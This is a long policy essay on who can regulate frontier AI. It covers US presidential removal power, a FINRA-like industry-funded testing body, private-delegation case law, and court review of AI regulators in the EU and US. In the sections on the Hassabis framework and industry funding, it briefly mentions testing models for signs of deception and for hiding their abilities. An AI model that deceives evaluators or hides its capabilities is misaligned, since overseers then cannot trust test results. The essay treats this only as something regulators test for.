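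The justices also left open whether Congress can protect the judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court from removal. Congress might therefore be able to create a separate tribunal for AI cases, although the Court's 2024 *Jarkesy* ruling on the right to a jury could limit the tribunal's power to impose fines.

#### Terms, votes and empty seats

Congress can still give commissioners staggered terms. The terms no longer protect commissioners from being fired, but they force a president who wants to replace the whole commission at once to fire people publicly instead of waiting for their terms to end. The replacements also need the Senate's consent.

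Voting rules could offer more protection against presidential control. The Congressional Research Service mentions requiring a quorum, which is a minimum number of members who must be present, or a supermajority vote. Suppose an AI commission has five seats, allows at most three members from one party, and needs four votes for any decision. The president's party could not make decisions alone. If the president fired the two opposition members, the remaining three could not decide anything, so the president could stop the commission from acting but could not use it to make decisions.

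Whether a paralysed commission protects the public depends on what the law lets companies do while it cannot act. If Halden needs the commission's approval to release a model, an empty commission blocks the release, and Halden will press the president to fill the seats. But Halden would want the seats left empty if it could release the model unless the commission objected. These voting rules are therefore much more effective under a licensing law, which makes Sunstein's uncertainty about licensing more important than it first appears.

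The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could leave an agency slow or unable to act, which would be dangerous in an emergency. To reduce that risk, the law could let a simple majority issue short-term emergency orders. It is also unclear how the Court would treat a four-vote rule. The justices have never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, but this rule would target a single commission and give the opposition a veto there.

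Congress could also decide in advance what happens if a court strikes down the members' protection from removal. Courts normally remove only that clause and leave the agency's powers in place, under the president's control. Legislators who would trust only an independent body with licensing could write into the law that the licensing power ends if the protection does, but they would risk having no licensing at all.

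#### Money

Fees from AI companies would free a commission from the yearly budget fight in Congress but do little to free it from the president, who could choose leaders unwilling to spend the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lending to households, gets its money from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom Trump had chosen, announced that he would not ask for the next payment. A law that fixed minimum spending on testing would help more than fees, because the 2025 order lets the budget office restrict spending only where the law allows.

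#### Standards and reasons

A more precise law leaves a president less to reinterpret. If the law required "reasonable" safety, the attorney general could decide what was reasonable, and every official would have to follow that reading. If it banned the release of any model that could break into a well-defended network without human help, the White House would have much less room to reinterpret it. Developers, and perhaps others, could also ask a court to apply the plain words, and judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute after *Loper Bright* (2024). Precise standards would also partly answer Gorsuch's objection, since Congress would be making more of the law itself. But Congress would have to update them frequently, which it tends not to do.

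Congress can also require the commission to publish its test results and its staff's recommendation before it decides. The president could still get the decision he wanted, but only by overruling the experts in public. Some results would be too dangerous to publish in full. Sunstein suggests that the commission he proposes might write its first report on AI risks in classified and unclassified versions, and it could do the same with its reports on individual models.

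#### The states

*Slaughter* concerns the president's power over federal officers and does not apply to state officials, whom no president can fire. California can enforce its law on frontier developers even if the president objects, and the attorney general who enforces it is elected separately from the governor. The states are therefore the most secure source of independent enforcement at present.

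State regulators are also limited. They have no right to see the federal government's secret tests, and California's law mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. Congress could override state laws with a federal one, and AI companies that dislike dealing with several regulators have a strong reason to ask for that.

### What the new Congress could do

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They could pass a bill for an AI commission, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Gorsuch described the same difficulty for Congress in taking back powers it has given away. A president has little reason to sign a bill with voting rules designed to frustrate him, though he may well sign one that creates an agency under his own control.

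Congress could start more modestly by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave it technical advice from the 1970s until legislators stopped funding it in 1995. They never repealed the law that created the office, so a new Congress could fund it again and have it evaluate AI models, which is the kind of independent work that *Slaughter* allows. The president would still have to sign the spending bill that included the money, but vetoing a whole budget over a small research office would be awkward.

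Congress can take other steps without the president's signature. Committees can demand the unpublished framework and question the officials who withdrew Anthropic's models. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees who will not commit to publishing the reasons for their decisions. A determined administration could resist the committees and appoint acting officials to get around the Senate, but either dispute would at least be public.

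## Could an industry-funded body under public oversight do the job?

In the summer of 2026 the head of Google DeepMind proposed a self-regulatory organisation for AI, and the Trump administration drew up a similar plan. Such a body could probably hire good people and test models well. Because it would be private, the president could not fire its leaders, as the Supreme Court's ruling now allows at almost any federal agency. But it could not safely make the final decision on whether a company may release a model, because American courts expect a government agency to keep control over decisions like that, and the president controls the agency.

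### How FINRA works

Both plans took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private non-profit corporation that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, supervises it.

Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. FINRA cannot issue subpoenas, but its rules require members to hand over documents and answer questions, and it can suspend or expel those that refuse. An expelled firm has to stop trading securities for the public, so members have a strong reason to cooperate.

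FINRA's members fund it through fees based mainly on their revenue, staff numbers and trading volume. FINRA also keeps the fines it collects, although its own policy limits how it can spend them.

FINRA writes its own rules, but most of them take effect only if the SEC approves them. The SEC publishes each proposal, takes comments and then approves or rejects it. The decision normally comes within 45 days but sometimes takes as long as eight months. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

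FINRA examiners visit every firm at least once every four years and the riskiest ones every year. If they find a breach and the firm will not settle, a panel of one professional hearing officer and two people from the industry usually hears the case. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, which reviews the case afresh, and finally to a federal court of appeals. A fine normally waits until the SEC has ruled. An expulsion could take effect at once, which later led to a lawsuit.

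### The Hassabis framework

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed that the United States set up a standards body that the federal government would oversee and the industry would mostly fund. According to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026), the body's board would include independent technical experts, winners of the Turing Award (computer science's highest honour), and people from government, industry and the open-source community.

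The body would choose a set of benchmarks and a pass mark for each. Any model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether people could download it. This could cover a small but powerful model that the European compute threshold would miss. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

At first, developers would voluntarily share frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for signs of deception, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories where national security was involved. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States.

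Hassabis expects the tests to change often, perhaps every quarter. Developers would help write the early ones, but the body would eventually write its own secret tests so that companies could not train their models to pass them.

His most ambitious idea is that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law, so this power would probably need an exemption from Congress or close government supervision. The framework also leaves out who would decide when the tests were ready to become compulsory and how a developer could appeal a failed test.

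Hassabis's plan drew praise from his rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei broadly agreed on outside testing and on a body that could limit access to models it considered too dangerous.

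### The administration's plan

Three days after Hassabis published his framework, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The new regulator would report to the SEC. Officials hoped to satisfy both banks worried about AI-assisted hacking and AI companies annoyed by June's improvised restrictions. Both industries would help set the safety standards. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was considering the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it.

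Claims Journal reports that it was unclear how the proposed body would test models, who would fund it and what the SEC would do. Sources also disagree about whom the body would report to. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, writes that it would report to a Treasury official. The SEC at least has decades of experience supervising a private regulator, though it knows little about AI.

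The plan probably did not include a power to block releases. *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in early July the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing. The administration also meant to act by executive order. FINRA's authority rests on a law that requires brokers to join it, and a president could not impose a similar requirement on AI companies without Congress.

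The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that a draft order circulated inside the administration for some weeks before it stalled. The delay was public by the end of August. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order had failed to win enough support among Trump's officials.

In mid-September Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that the government already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026). A week later Bessent said in an interview that the companies had to take responsibility themselves and that the government would not be their "liability shield". On 25 September Trump announced that Bessent would not become his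 AI czar. Trump planned instead to appoint an AI adviser and create an "AI force", but gave no details (The Straits Times, *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar*, 2026).

#### The companies go ahead without the government

By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on a body of their own. Stan reports that they tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but nobody has explained how it would enforce them.

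The companies had wanted federal oversight and dropped it only when the administration's plan stalled. Without it, they would be copying FINRA's industry funding but not the federal oversight, which matters more. A broker in a dispute with FINRA cannot simply leave, because the law would put it out of business. An AI company that disliked a test result could resign from the Standards Authority and release its model the next day. It would face some embarrassment, and perhaps trouble with its insurers or large customers, but that is a weak deterrent when a rival is about to release something better.

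### The case for industry funding

The best argument for a FINRA-like body is that it could afford to hire skilled researchers. Someone who can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities can earn a great deal at the company that built it, and few governments will match that pay. A private body does not have to follow civil service pay scales. Hassabis also points out that large-scale testing needs a lot of computing power, which the industry could fund more easily than a legislature could.

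Without industry funding, the European AI Office has a small staff and has been slow to hire. An industry-funded body could probably have filled the same posts within a few months.

Staff who had recently worked at AI companies would also know what to check. If a developer described how it had tested a model, someone who had run such tests would notice which ones were missing, while an outsider might accept the account.

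A public agency could also have most of the advantages of an industry-funded body. ESMA and AMLA charge financial firms compulsory fees without giving them control, and legislators can let a regulator pay its staff more than the rest of the civil service. The case for a private body therefore depends mainly on speed and distance from politicians, which fees alone do not provide.

A private body can move faster on testing because it can rent computers or change a test without going through government purchasing rules. That advantage would shrink if a federal agency had to approve every change. If the body updated its tests each quarter and the agency took eight months to review each update, as the SEC sometimes does with FINRA's rules, two newer versions would be waiting by the time the first took effect. The law already lets FINRA make some minor rule changes immediately and gives the SEC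 60 days to suspend them. Congress could treat new AI tests the same way.

#### Distance from the White House

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, makes the argument from distance but uses it against the administration's plan. He writes that after the ruling on removal, every federal AI regulator, including a FINRA for AI that reports to the Treasury, would ultimately answer to an official whom the president can fire at will.

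He would instead copy how international accounting standards are set. In 1973 the accounting profession formed a committee in London to write them, and the profession ran it for the next quarter of a century. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until it reformed. In 2001 a new board took over, with full-time members who gave up their ties to accounting firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but nothing else. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

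An AI version would write down what developers must do before a release, and outside auditors would check that each developer had done it. A president would find it hard to pressure a board whose members he could not appoint or fire.

The comparison with accounting has two weaknesses. First, accounting standards matter because governments require companies to follow them, so the president's officials would still decide how much force an American AI standard had. Second, companies pay their own auditors. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress ended the profession's self-supervision in 2002 and put auditors under a new board. AI auditors would want to keep their clients as much as Enron's did, and their subject would be less settled than accounting.

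### The case against

Developers would pay the people who decide whether they can sell their products. The Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA guards against this problem by giving public members a majority on its board, but the article warns of "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest.

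The small number of AI developers makes this worse. FINRA has thousands of members, so the average firm pays about 0.03 percent of the members' total contribution. If 15 AI developers shared the cost of a regulator equally, each would pay almost 7 percent, and in practice the three or four largest would probably pay most of it. FINRA can expel a small broker and lose very little income, but an AI body that expelled Google would lose a large part of its income, as well as access to some of the models it most needed to test.

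Brokers also find it easier to monitor one another because there are so many of them. Large banks, small brokers and online traders want different things from FINRA, and each group complains if the rules favour another. The leading AI developers share an interest in tests that all of them can pass, even though they are rivals and each would like to see another's model fail. An AI body would have few other members to object to such tests.

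Some smaller competitors already suspect the leading companies' motives. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Hassabis's plan partly meets this objection because it exempts weaker models. But as soon as its models became good enough to compete, a company like Cohere would be subject to tests that its largest rivals had helped write.

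Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, draws on financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. That seems right for AI as well, but it is difficult to decide how narrow the role should be.

### Conditions for a body worth trusting

The Council on Foreign Relations article supports the general idea but argues that everything depends on the design. Its main condition is that three jobs be kept separate and funded separately: deciding what counts as safe, building the testing tools, and evaluating the models. It argues that AI companies should not fund the writing of safety standards but could pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through an existing engineering group such as MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks.

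Under this arrangement, fees from Halden, the imaginary developer, could help pay for a simulated company network on which evaluators test hacking skills. A group with no industry money would decide how far into that network a model may get before it is too dangerous to release. Halden might still try to influence the network's design, but it would have less control over how the result was interpreted. The separation would be hard to maintain, because the people who understand the equipment best would have strong views about the standard.

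The body would also need guaranteed access to the models. At present, companies decide for each release whether to give evaluators access, usually under a confidentiality agreement. Evaluators who depend on a company's permission have a reason to soften their criticism. Congress could require access by law, which the companies' own Standards Authority cannot do.

FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was itself a national security asset, but a list of the ways a new model can attack a power grid would be such an asset. A body with early access to every leading model would attract foreign spies. It might turn into a branch of the intelligence agencies if they took charge of its security, but without their involvement it might miss dangers that only they knew how to recognise.

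The article also expresses doubt that foreign governments would accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards, or that the public would trust one that ignored jobs and privacy. Covering jobs and privacy may be too much to ask of a laboratory that tests models for cyberattacks. Work on employment and inequality would involve it in questions that technical experts have no special right to settle.

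### How much power can a private body have?

In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and working hours for their competitors. The judges objected to giving private companies public power over rivals whose interests might conflict with their own. Four years later the Court accepted a revised scheme in which coal producers only proposed minimum prices, and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. Courts still follow roughly the same rule, allowing a private body to help a public agency as long as the agency is in charge.

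#### Horse racing

Recent litigation has been about how much control a public agency must have over a private regulator. In 2020 Congress gave a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, responsibility for doping and safety rules in American horse racing, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court ruled this unconstitutional because the FTC could check whether the Authority's rules were consistent with the law but could not reject them as bad policy. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC change the rules.

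The Fifth Circuit then accepted the Authority's role in making rules but in July 2024 struck down its enforcement powers. The Authority could investigate people, search their premises and punish them before the FTC had any say, and the judges thought an appeal to the FTC afterwards came too late. Two other appeals courts disagreed, mainly because the FTC could review penalties and use its power over the rules to control how the Authority enforced them. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the Fifth Circuit and one of the other two courts to reconsider. It had just ruled in *Consumers' Research* that a private non-profit could help run a telephone subsidy fund because a federal agency made the final decisions.

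#### The broker that FINRA tried to expel

The lawsuit over expulsion is even closer to the problem of blocking a model. FINRA accused Alpine Securities, a broker in Utah, of ignoring an earlier order and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it. Alpine sued. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA could continue its hearing but could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the deadline for requesting a review had passed. Expulsion would probably have destroyed the firm before any public official reviewed the case. The ruling was preliminary and did not affect most of FINRA's work.

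A private body that blocked Halden's next model would run a similar risk. Losing one release is less drastic than losing the right to do business, but a few weeks can matter a great deal in this market, and Halden could not recover them by winning later. Requiring a pass, as Hassabis eventually wants, instead of allowing a veto would make little difference, because the body could still block the model by refusing to pass it.

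Congress could reduce the risk by making the body's finding a recommendation. A federal agency would examine it within, say, ten days and issue the order itself. In an emergency, the agency could suspend the release while it reviewed the evidence. To satisfy the courts, the agency would need enough experts of its own to disagree with the private body now and then, so the government would still have to hire some of the scarce experts that the private body was supposed to save it from hiring.

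An AI regulator modelled on FINRA could keep politicians out of the testing, but the decision to act on the results would still return to the president. Giving the government control over the regulator's board would not help. The SEC appoints the members of the auditing board that Congress created after Enron, and in 2010 the Supreme Court treated that board as part of the government, although the law calls it a private corporation.

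In the European Union, the bodies in the 1958 scrap-metal case were also private, and the Court objected to giving them wide discretion. The EU would face less legal risk if it charged AI companies fees to fund a public agency.

The table compares a FINRA-like body with an independent public agency like the EU's AMLA, a kind of agency the United States can probably no longer create.

| | FINRA-like body | Independent public agency |
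|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The president cannot fire its leaders but controls the agency above it. Its members pay for it. | Politicians cannot direct its decisions or fire its leaders at will. |
| Legitimacy | Expertise, industry support and public oversight. Outsiders may see it as the industry's own body. | A public mandate, expertise and open procedures. Voters cannot remove its leaders. |
| Judicial review | Internal appeal, then the supervising agency, then a court. | Usually a board of appeal, then a court. |
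| Insulation | Far from ministries, close to the companies. Needs special arrangements to handle secrets. | Separate from both, though it can share secrets with other public bodies more easily. |

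## Who can challenge an AI regulator's decisions in court?

In Europe and the United States, a company that receives an order or a fine from an AI regulator can almost always challenge it in court. Others, including businesses that depend on the company's model, find it much harder to sue, and hardly anyone can force a regulator to act. Moving supervision from the European Commission to an agency would probably give developers an extra appeal, heard by technical experts. It would do little for anyone else unless legislators also created new rights to sue.

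### Suing the Commission

Because the AI Office's decisions are legally the Commission's, the Commission is the defendant in any challenge. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the developer has two months, plus ten days for distance, to ask the General Court to annul a decision. The developer must show that the Commission lacked the power to make the decision, broke an important procedural rule, got the law wrong or misused its powers.

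The judges have the most freedom over fines. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine on a model developer, a power lawyers call unlimited jurisdiction. But they can only annul or uphold an order to withdraw a model. If Halden, the imaginary developer, thinks the Commission should have restricted access to its model instead of banning it, the court cannot order that restriction, but it can annul the ban and leave the Commission to decide again.

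The decision must also be binding. For AI systems, the European Parliament and Council distinguished a simple request for information, which a company may ignore, from a formal decision, which it must obey and can challenge. The distinction is less clear for AI models. Mätzler notes that the Office titled its first requests to developers "Simple request for information", but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer for failing to comply with a request. A developer could therefore argue that even a simple request is binding.

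The social network X's response to a fine shows how a company is likely to use these rights. Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA* reports that Elon Musk, X and xAI Holdings each challenged the first fine under the Digital Services Act in the General Court in February 2026. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), xAI wants the court to annul the whole decision, or at least the part addressed to xAI. If the court does neither, xAI wants it to annul some or all of the fines.

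The first case under the AI Act may come soon. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December. EU judges may then have to decide whether the Act applies to last summer's incidents, and they would do so without deferring to the Commission.

#### Before the decision

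A court can annul a decision if the Commission ignored the developer's rights during the investigation. In 2022 the General Court annulled a €997 million competition fine on the chipmaker Qualcomm, partly because the Commission had not kept proper records of its meetings with other companies.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to send a model developer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine, and to allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can see the documents behind the findings with business secrets removed, while its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full versions.

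The same regulation lets the Commission act much faster in an emergency. If a model threatens serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can keep it off the market before opening proceedings, based on an initial view that the developer broke the rules. The regulation provides no separate hearing for this emergency step, although the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives companies a general right to be heard first.

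Inspections, which the Office can so far carry out only for AI systems, are reviewed differently. If a national judge has to authorise one, the judge checks only that it is not arbitrary or excessive. The judge can ask the Office why it suspects the company and how serious the suspected breach is, but cannot demand the case file. Only the EU's courts can rule whether the inspection was lawful, and they do so long after it has taken place. For example, the Commission searched several French supermarket groups in February 2017, and the Court of Justice annulled the inspection decisions in March 2023.

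### The extra appeal at an agency

The Treaty lets legislators require companies to go to an agency's board of appeal before they go to court. Under the Meroni doctrine, legislators can give an agency discretion only if courts can review how the agency uses it, so an appeal to the board can precede court review but cannot replace it.

The boards differ in their powers. At the European Chemicals Agency, a panel with legal and technical members can take any decision the agency could have taken, or send the case back. An appeal there automatically suspends the agency's decision. At the aviation safety agency, EASA, an appeal does not suspend the decision, which makes sense when the agency has just found an aircraft unsafe. The board that ESMA shares with the EU's banking and insurance agencies can suspend a decision during an appeal, but its final ruling can only confirm the decision or send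 it back with findings the agency must follow.

In 2018 ESMA fined five Nordic banks €495,000 each for publishing credit ratings without authorisation. On appeal, the financial board agreed that the banks had broken the rules but disagreed that they had been negligent, and ESMA dropped the fines.

The best reason to have a board of appeal is that it can examine the science more closely than a court would. In 2019 the General Court held that the chemicals agency's board should do more than look for obvious errors, because its members have the expertise to do so. The board has to decide whether the company's scientific objections are right, but it doesn't repeat the whole assessment. The energy regulators' agency's board checked only for obvious errors when it reviewed a refusal to exempt Aquind, a planned power cable between England and France, from some market rules. The General Court ruled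 that this was not enough, and the Court of Justice agreed in 2023.

An AI board could therefore ask whether the evaluators gave Halden's model too much help, or whether another laboratory could repeat their result. Finding independent members would be hard, since most people able to answer these questions have worked for a developer or hope to.

Bruegel recommends a weaker form of review for its proposed platform agency, an Administrative Board of Review like the one at AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority. Such a board gives an opinion, and the agency's leaders then decide again but need not follow it. This process is quick, but a developer would reasonably trust a board more if it could overrule the agency.

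#### Fewer appeals at the top

Someone who loses against the Commission in the General Court can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. For cases that have been through an agency's board of appeal, the Court of Justice accepts an appeal only if it raises an issue significant for the unity, consistency or development of EU law. This restriction first applied in 2019 to four agencies, including those for chemicals and aviation, and in 2024 legislators extended it to six more, including ESMA. It also covers any board of appeal created after May 2019 that companies must use before going to court.

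The Court has agreed to hear very few cases. A dispute between Halden and an agency would therefore usually end in the General Court, while the same dispute with the Commission could continue for years.

### How closely do judges check technical findings?

EU judges traditionally leave complex technical and economic assessments to the regulator. They check that the regulator followed the procedure, gave reasons, got the facts right and made no "manifest error", meaning a mistake serious enough to make the conclusion implausible.

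Competition cases have made this test stricter. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), about a blocked merger, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it supports the conclusion. In 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion over its rebates to computer makers, and the General Court upheld the fine in 2014. The Court of Justice sent the case back because the General Court had not examined Intel's criticisms of the Commission's economic test. The General Court then examined them, found the economic test incomplete and annulled the fine. The Court of Justice confirmed that result in October 2024, 15 years after the original decision.

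A case about titanium dioxide, a white pigment, is closer to AI testing. The Commission classified some powders as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled, relying on experts who had reviewed a study on rats. The experts used the density of single particles to judge whether the powder had simply overloaded the rats' lungs, but the particles form looser clumps that take up more room. The General Court annulled the classification in 2022 because the experts had left out a relevant factor, which it could do without deciding whether the powder causes cancer. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2025.

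Judges would probably treat a finding that a model poses systemic risk the same way. If the Commission relied on a test in which Halden's model broke into a network, they would not rerun the test. But they might annul the finding if the evaluators had ignored the safeguards on the version that Halden sells, or had reported one success in a hundred attempts without mentioning the failures. A regulator that publishes its methods and addresses contrary evidence should win most of these cases.

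The regulator could probably act before a disaster happened. In 2002 the General Court upheld an EU ban on a Pfizer antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists had not yet proved that it endangered people. The judges required a proper scientific assessment and a risk that was more than purely hypothetical. The ruling would help an AI regulator guard against a kind of attack that nobody has carried out yet, provided it had test results as evidence.

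#### Disputes over classification

Novelli and colleagues expect many disputes over the systemic-risk label, especially from developers of models below the computing threshold. They compare these with Zalando's and Amazon's challenges to their classification as very large platforms, which the General Court rejected in 2025. Neither company delayed the rules much, because going to court does not by itself suspend a decision. Amazon persuaded a judge to suspend its duty to publish a database of its advertisements, but the Court of Justice reversed the suspension six months later.

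A developer may do better by going back to the Commission. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer notifying the Commission of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is exceptionally safe. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, provided it has new reasons.

### The Office's hidden influence

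Judges can review only the information they can see, and Novelli and colleagues worry that the AI Office's opacity could also weaken appeals, mainly appeals against the detailed rules that the Commission adopts under the Act with the Office's help. They recommend recording the Office's contributions in published committee records and in the memoranda that accompany new rules.

The 2026 procedural regulation leaves much of the same problem in individual cases. A developer's right to see the file does not cover the internal documents of the Commission, the scientific panel or national authorities. Suppose a commissioner told officials to be hard on Halden because of a trade dispute. Halden could ask the court to annul the resulting decision for misuse of powers, but it could not demand the internal emails that would prove it.

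An agency would probably keep its internal documents private too. Its decisions would still be easier to contest in one respect, because the investigators would belong to the body that signed the decision, and a board of appeal could question them about it. If the Commission had to endorse the agency's decision, it would again be somewhat harder to see how the decision was reached.

### Complainants, customers and campaigners

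Under *Article 85* of the EU AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authorities. According to *EU AI Act Decoded*, by the law firm Steptoe, complainants do not seem to need a personal stake. But authorities only have to take complaints "into account". Steptoe adds that the Act's rights are more limited than those in other EU laws, such as the data protection law, which lets people go to court if the authority rejects or ignores their complaint.

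Fewer people can make formal complaints about models. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes a general complaints tool, a channel for downstream providers and an anonymous channel for whistleblowers. Downstream providers, which build products on someone else's model, can report a developer that withholds technical information or neglects systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A campaign group that builds no such products cannot use the downstream channel, even if it knows more about the risks than the providers do.

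Suing is harder than complaining, because someone who did not receive the decision must usually show that it concerns them directly and individually. Since a 1963 case about a German importer of clementines, a decision has concerned someone individually only if it affects them because of something that sets them apart from everyone else. The importer failed because anyone could import clementines. By the same reasoning, a start-up that lost its legal research tool when the Commission withdrew Halden's model might fail because anyone could have built on that model.

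The start-up would have a better chance if the decision interfered with its own contract. The French broadcaster Canal+ challenged promises that Paramount had made to the Commission, because the promises stopped Paramount from honouring parts of its licensing deal with Canal+. The Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to accept them in 2020. A customer with an exclusive contract could try the same argument if Halden promised the Commission that it would restrict its model.

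Campaign groups rarely pass the test of individual concern, but legislators can make an exception. EU environmental law lets qualifying groups ask an institution or agency to review its own decision and then challenge the answer in court. The AI Act could include a similar right for systemic risk, whichever body enforced it.

### When the regulator does nothing

Bruegel observes that proving a regulator should have opened a case is difficult, since often only the regulator and the company have the evidence. Under Article 265 of the Treaty, a complainant must also call on the institution to act and wait two months before suing. Any reply, even a refusal, normally ends the claim for failure to act. The complainant must then challenge the refusal, but a refusal to use a discretionary power often cannot be challenged.

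A late reply can defeat a lawsuit over a missed deadline. Access Info, a group that campaigns for open government, sued the Commission for missing the deadline on a request for documents about food labelling. The Commission had refused the request almost two months late but just before the group filed its case, so the General Court ruled the action inadmissible.

Downstream providers have slightly more protection under the AI Act. If their complaint led the Commission to open proceedings, the Commission must hear them before closing the case, but they have no such right if it never opens proceedings.

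Creating an agency would not by itself solve this, because Article 265 applies to agencies on the same terms. The company SV Capital asked the European Banking Authority to investigate a bank, and the agency declined. The board of appeal heard SV Capital's appeal and dismissed it, but the General Court then ruled that the board should not have heard it, since the refusal was discretionary. The Court of Justice agreed in 2016. Legislators setting up an AI agency could avoid this result by requiring it to give a reasoned reply to every serious complaint within, say, four months, and by letting complainants appeal a refusal to the board. This would take staff time, but it would make it harder for the agency to drop a case without explanation.

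### Challenging a regulator in the United States

American courts review most federal regulators under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Judges set aside a final decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", exceeds the agency's powers or ignores required procedures. The agency must have considered the relevant evidence and explained its choice. These rules are much the same for departments and commissions, whether or not the president can fire their leaders.

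More people can sue in the United States than in the EU. A start-up that lost its product because of an order against Halden could usually show the concrete injury that American courts require, although a campaign group would normally need a member who had been injured. A regulator's inaction is almost as hard to challenge as it is in Europe. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs used in executions. The Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

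The Act also does not cover some decisions that matter for AI. Congress exempted most decisions under the export control law, so Anthropic could not have used the Act to challenge the Commerce Department's order of June 2026. It would have needed a narrower claim, for instance that the order was unconstitutional. The Act would probably not cover a laboratory that tested models for Congress either, because it does not apply to Congress. A developer regulated by a body like FINRA would normally challenge the final order of the agency that supervises that body.

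#### Loper Bright and the meaning of the law

For 40 years, courts accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can give weight to the agency's view if it is persuasive, and they must respect any discretion that Congress has clearly given the agency.

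Suppose Congress regulated any "new frontier model" and Halden released an old model with extensive extra training. Judges would decide for themselves whether that model counts as new. But whether it can help someone make a pathogen is a question of fact, and *Loper Bright* didn't change how judges defer to agencies on such questions. In a 2025 case about the environmental review of a Utah railway, the Supreme Court again told judges to defer substantially to an agency's factual and technical choices. A law that names the dangerous capabilities and lets the regulator choose the tests would therefore be safer in court than one that leaves the regulator to define its own scope.

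#### Jarkesy and the right to a jury

*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) limits when an agency can impose fines without a jury trial. The SEC had fined a hedge fund manager, George Jarkesy, and his firm $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury because the claim resembled fraud claims that ordinary courts have long heard and the fine was meant to punish him.

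The Supreme Court left in place a 1977 decision that let officials impose workplace safety fines without a jury, because those rules were technical and had no equivalent in older law. A federal AI regulator could argue that a fine for skipping a required test is similar. Lying to customers about a model's safety looks much more like fraud, so the regulator would probably have to sue in federal court to fine a company for it. The same rule applies to executive departments and commissions. Whether it applies to a private body's fines is less settled, especially once a federal agency has confirmed them.

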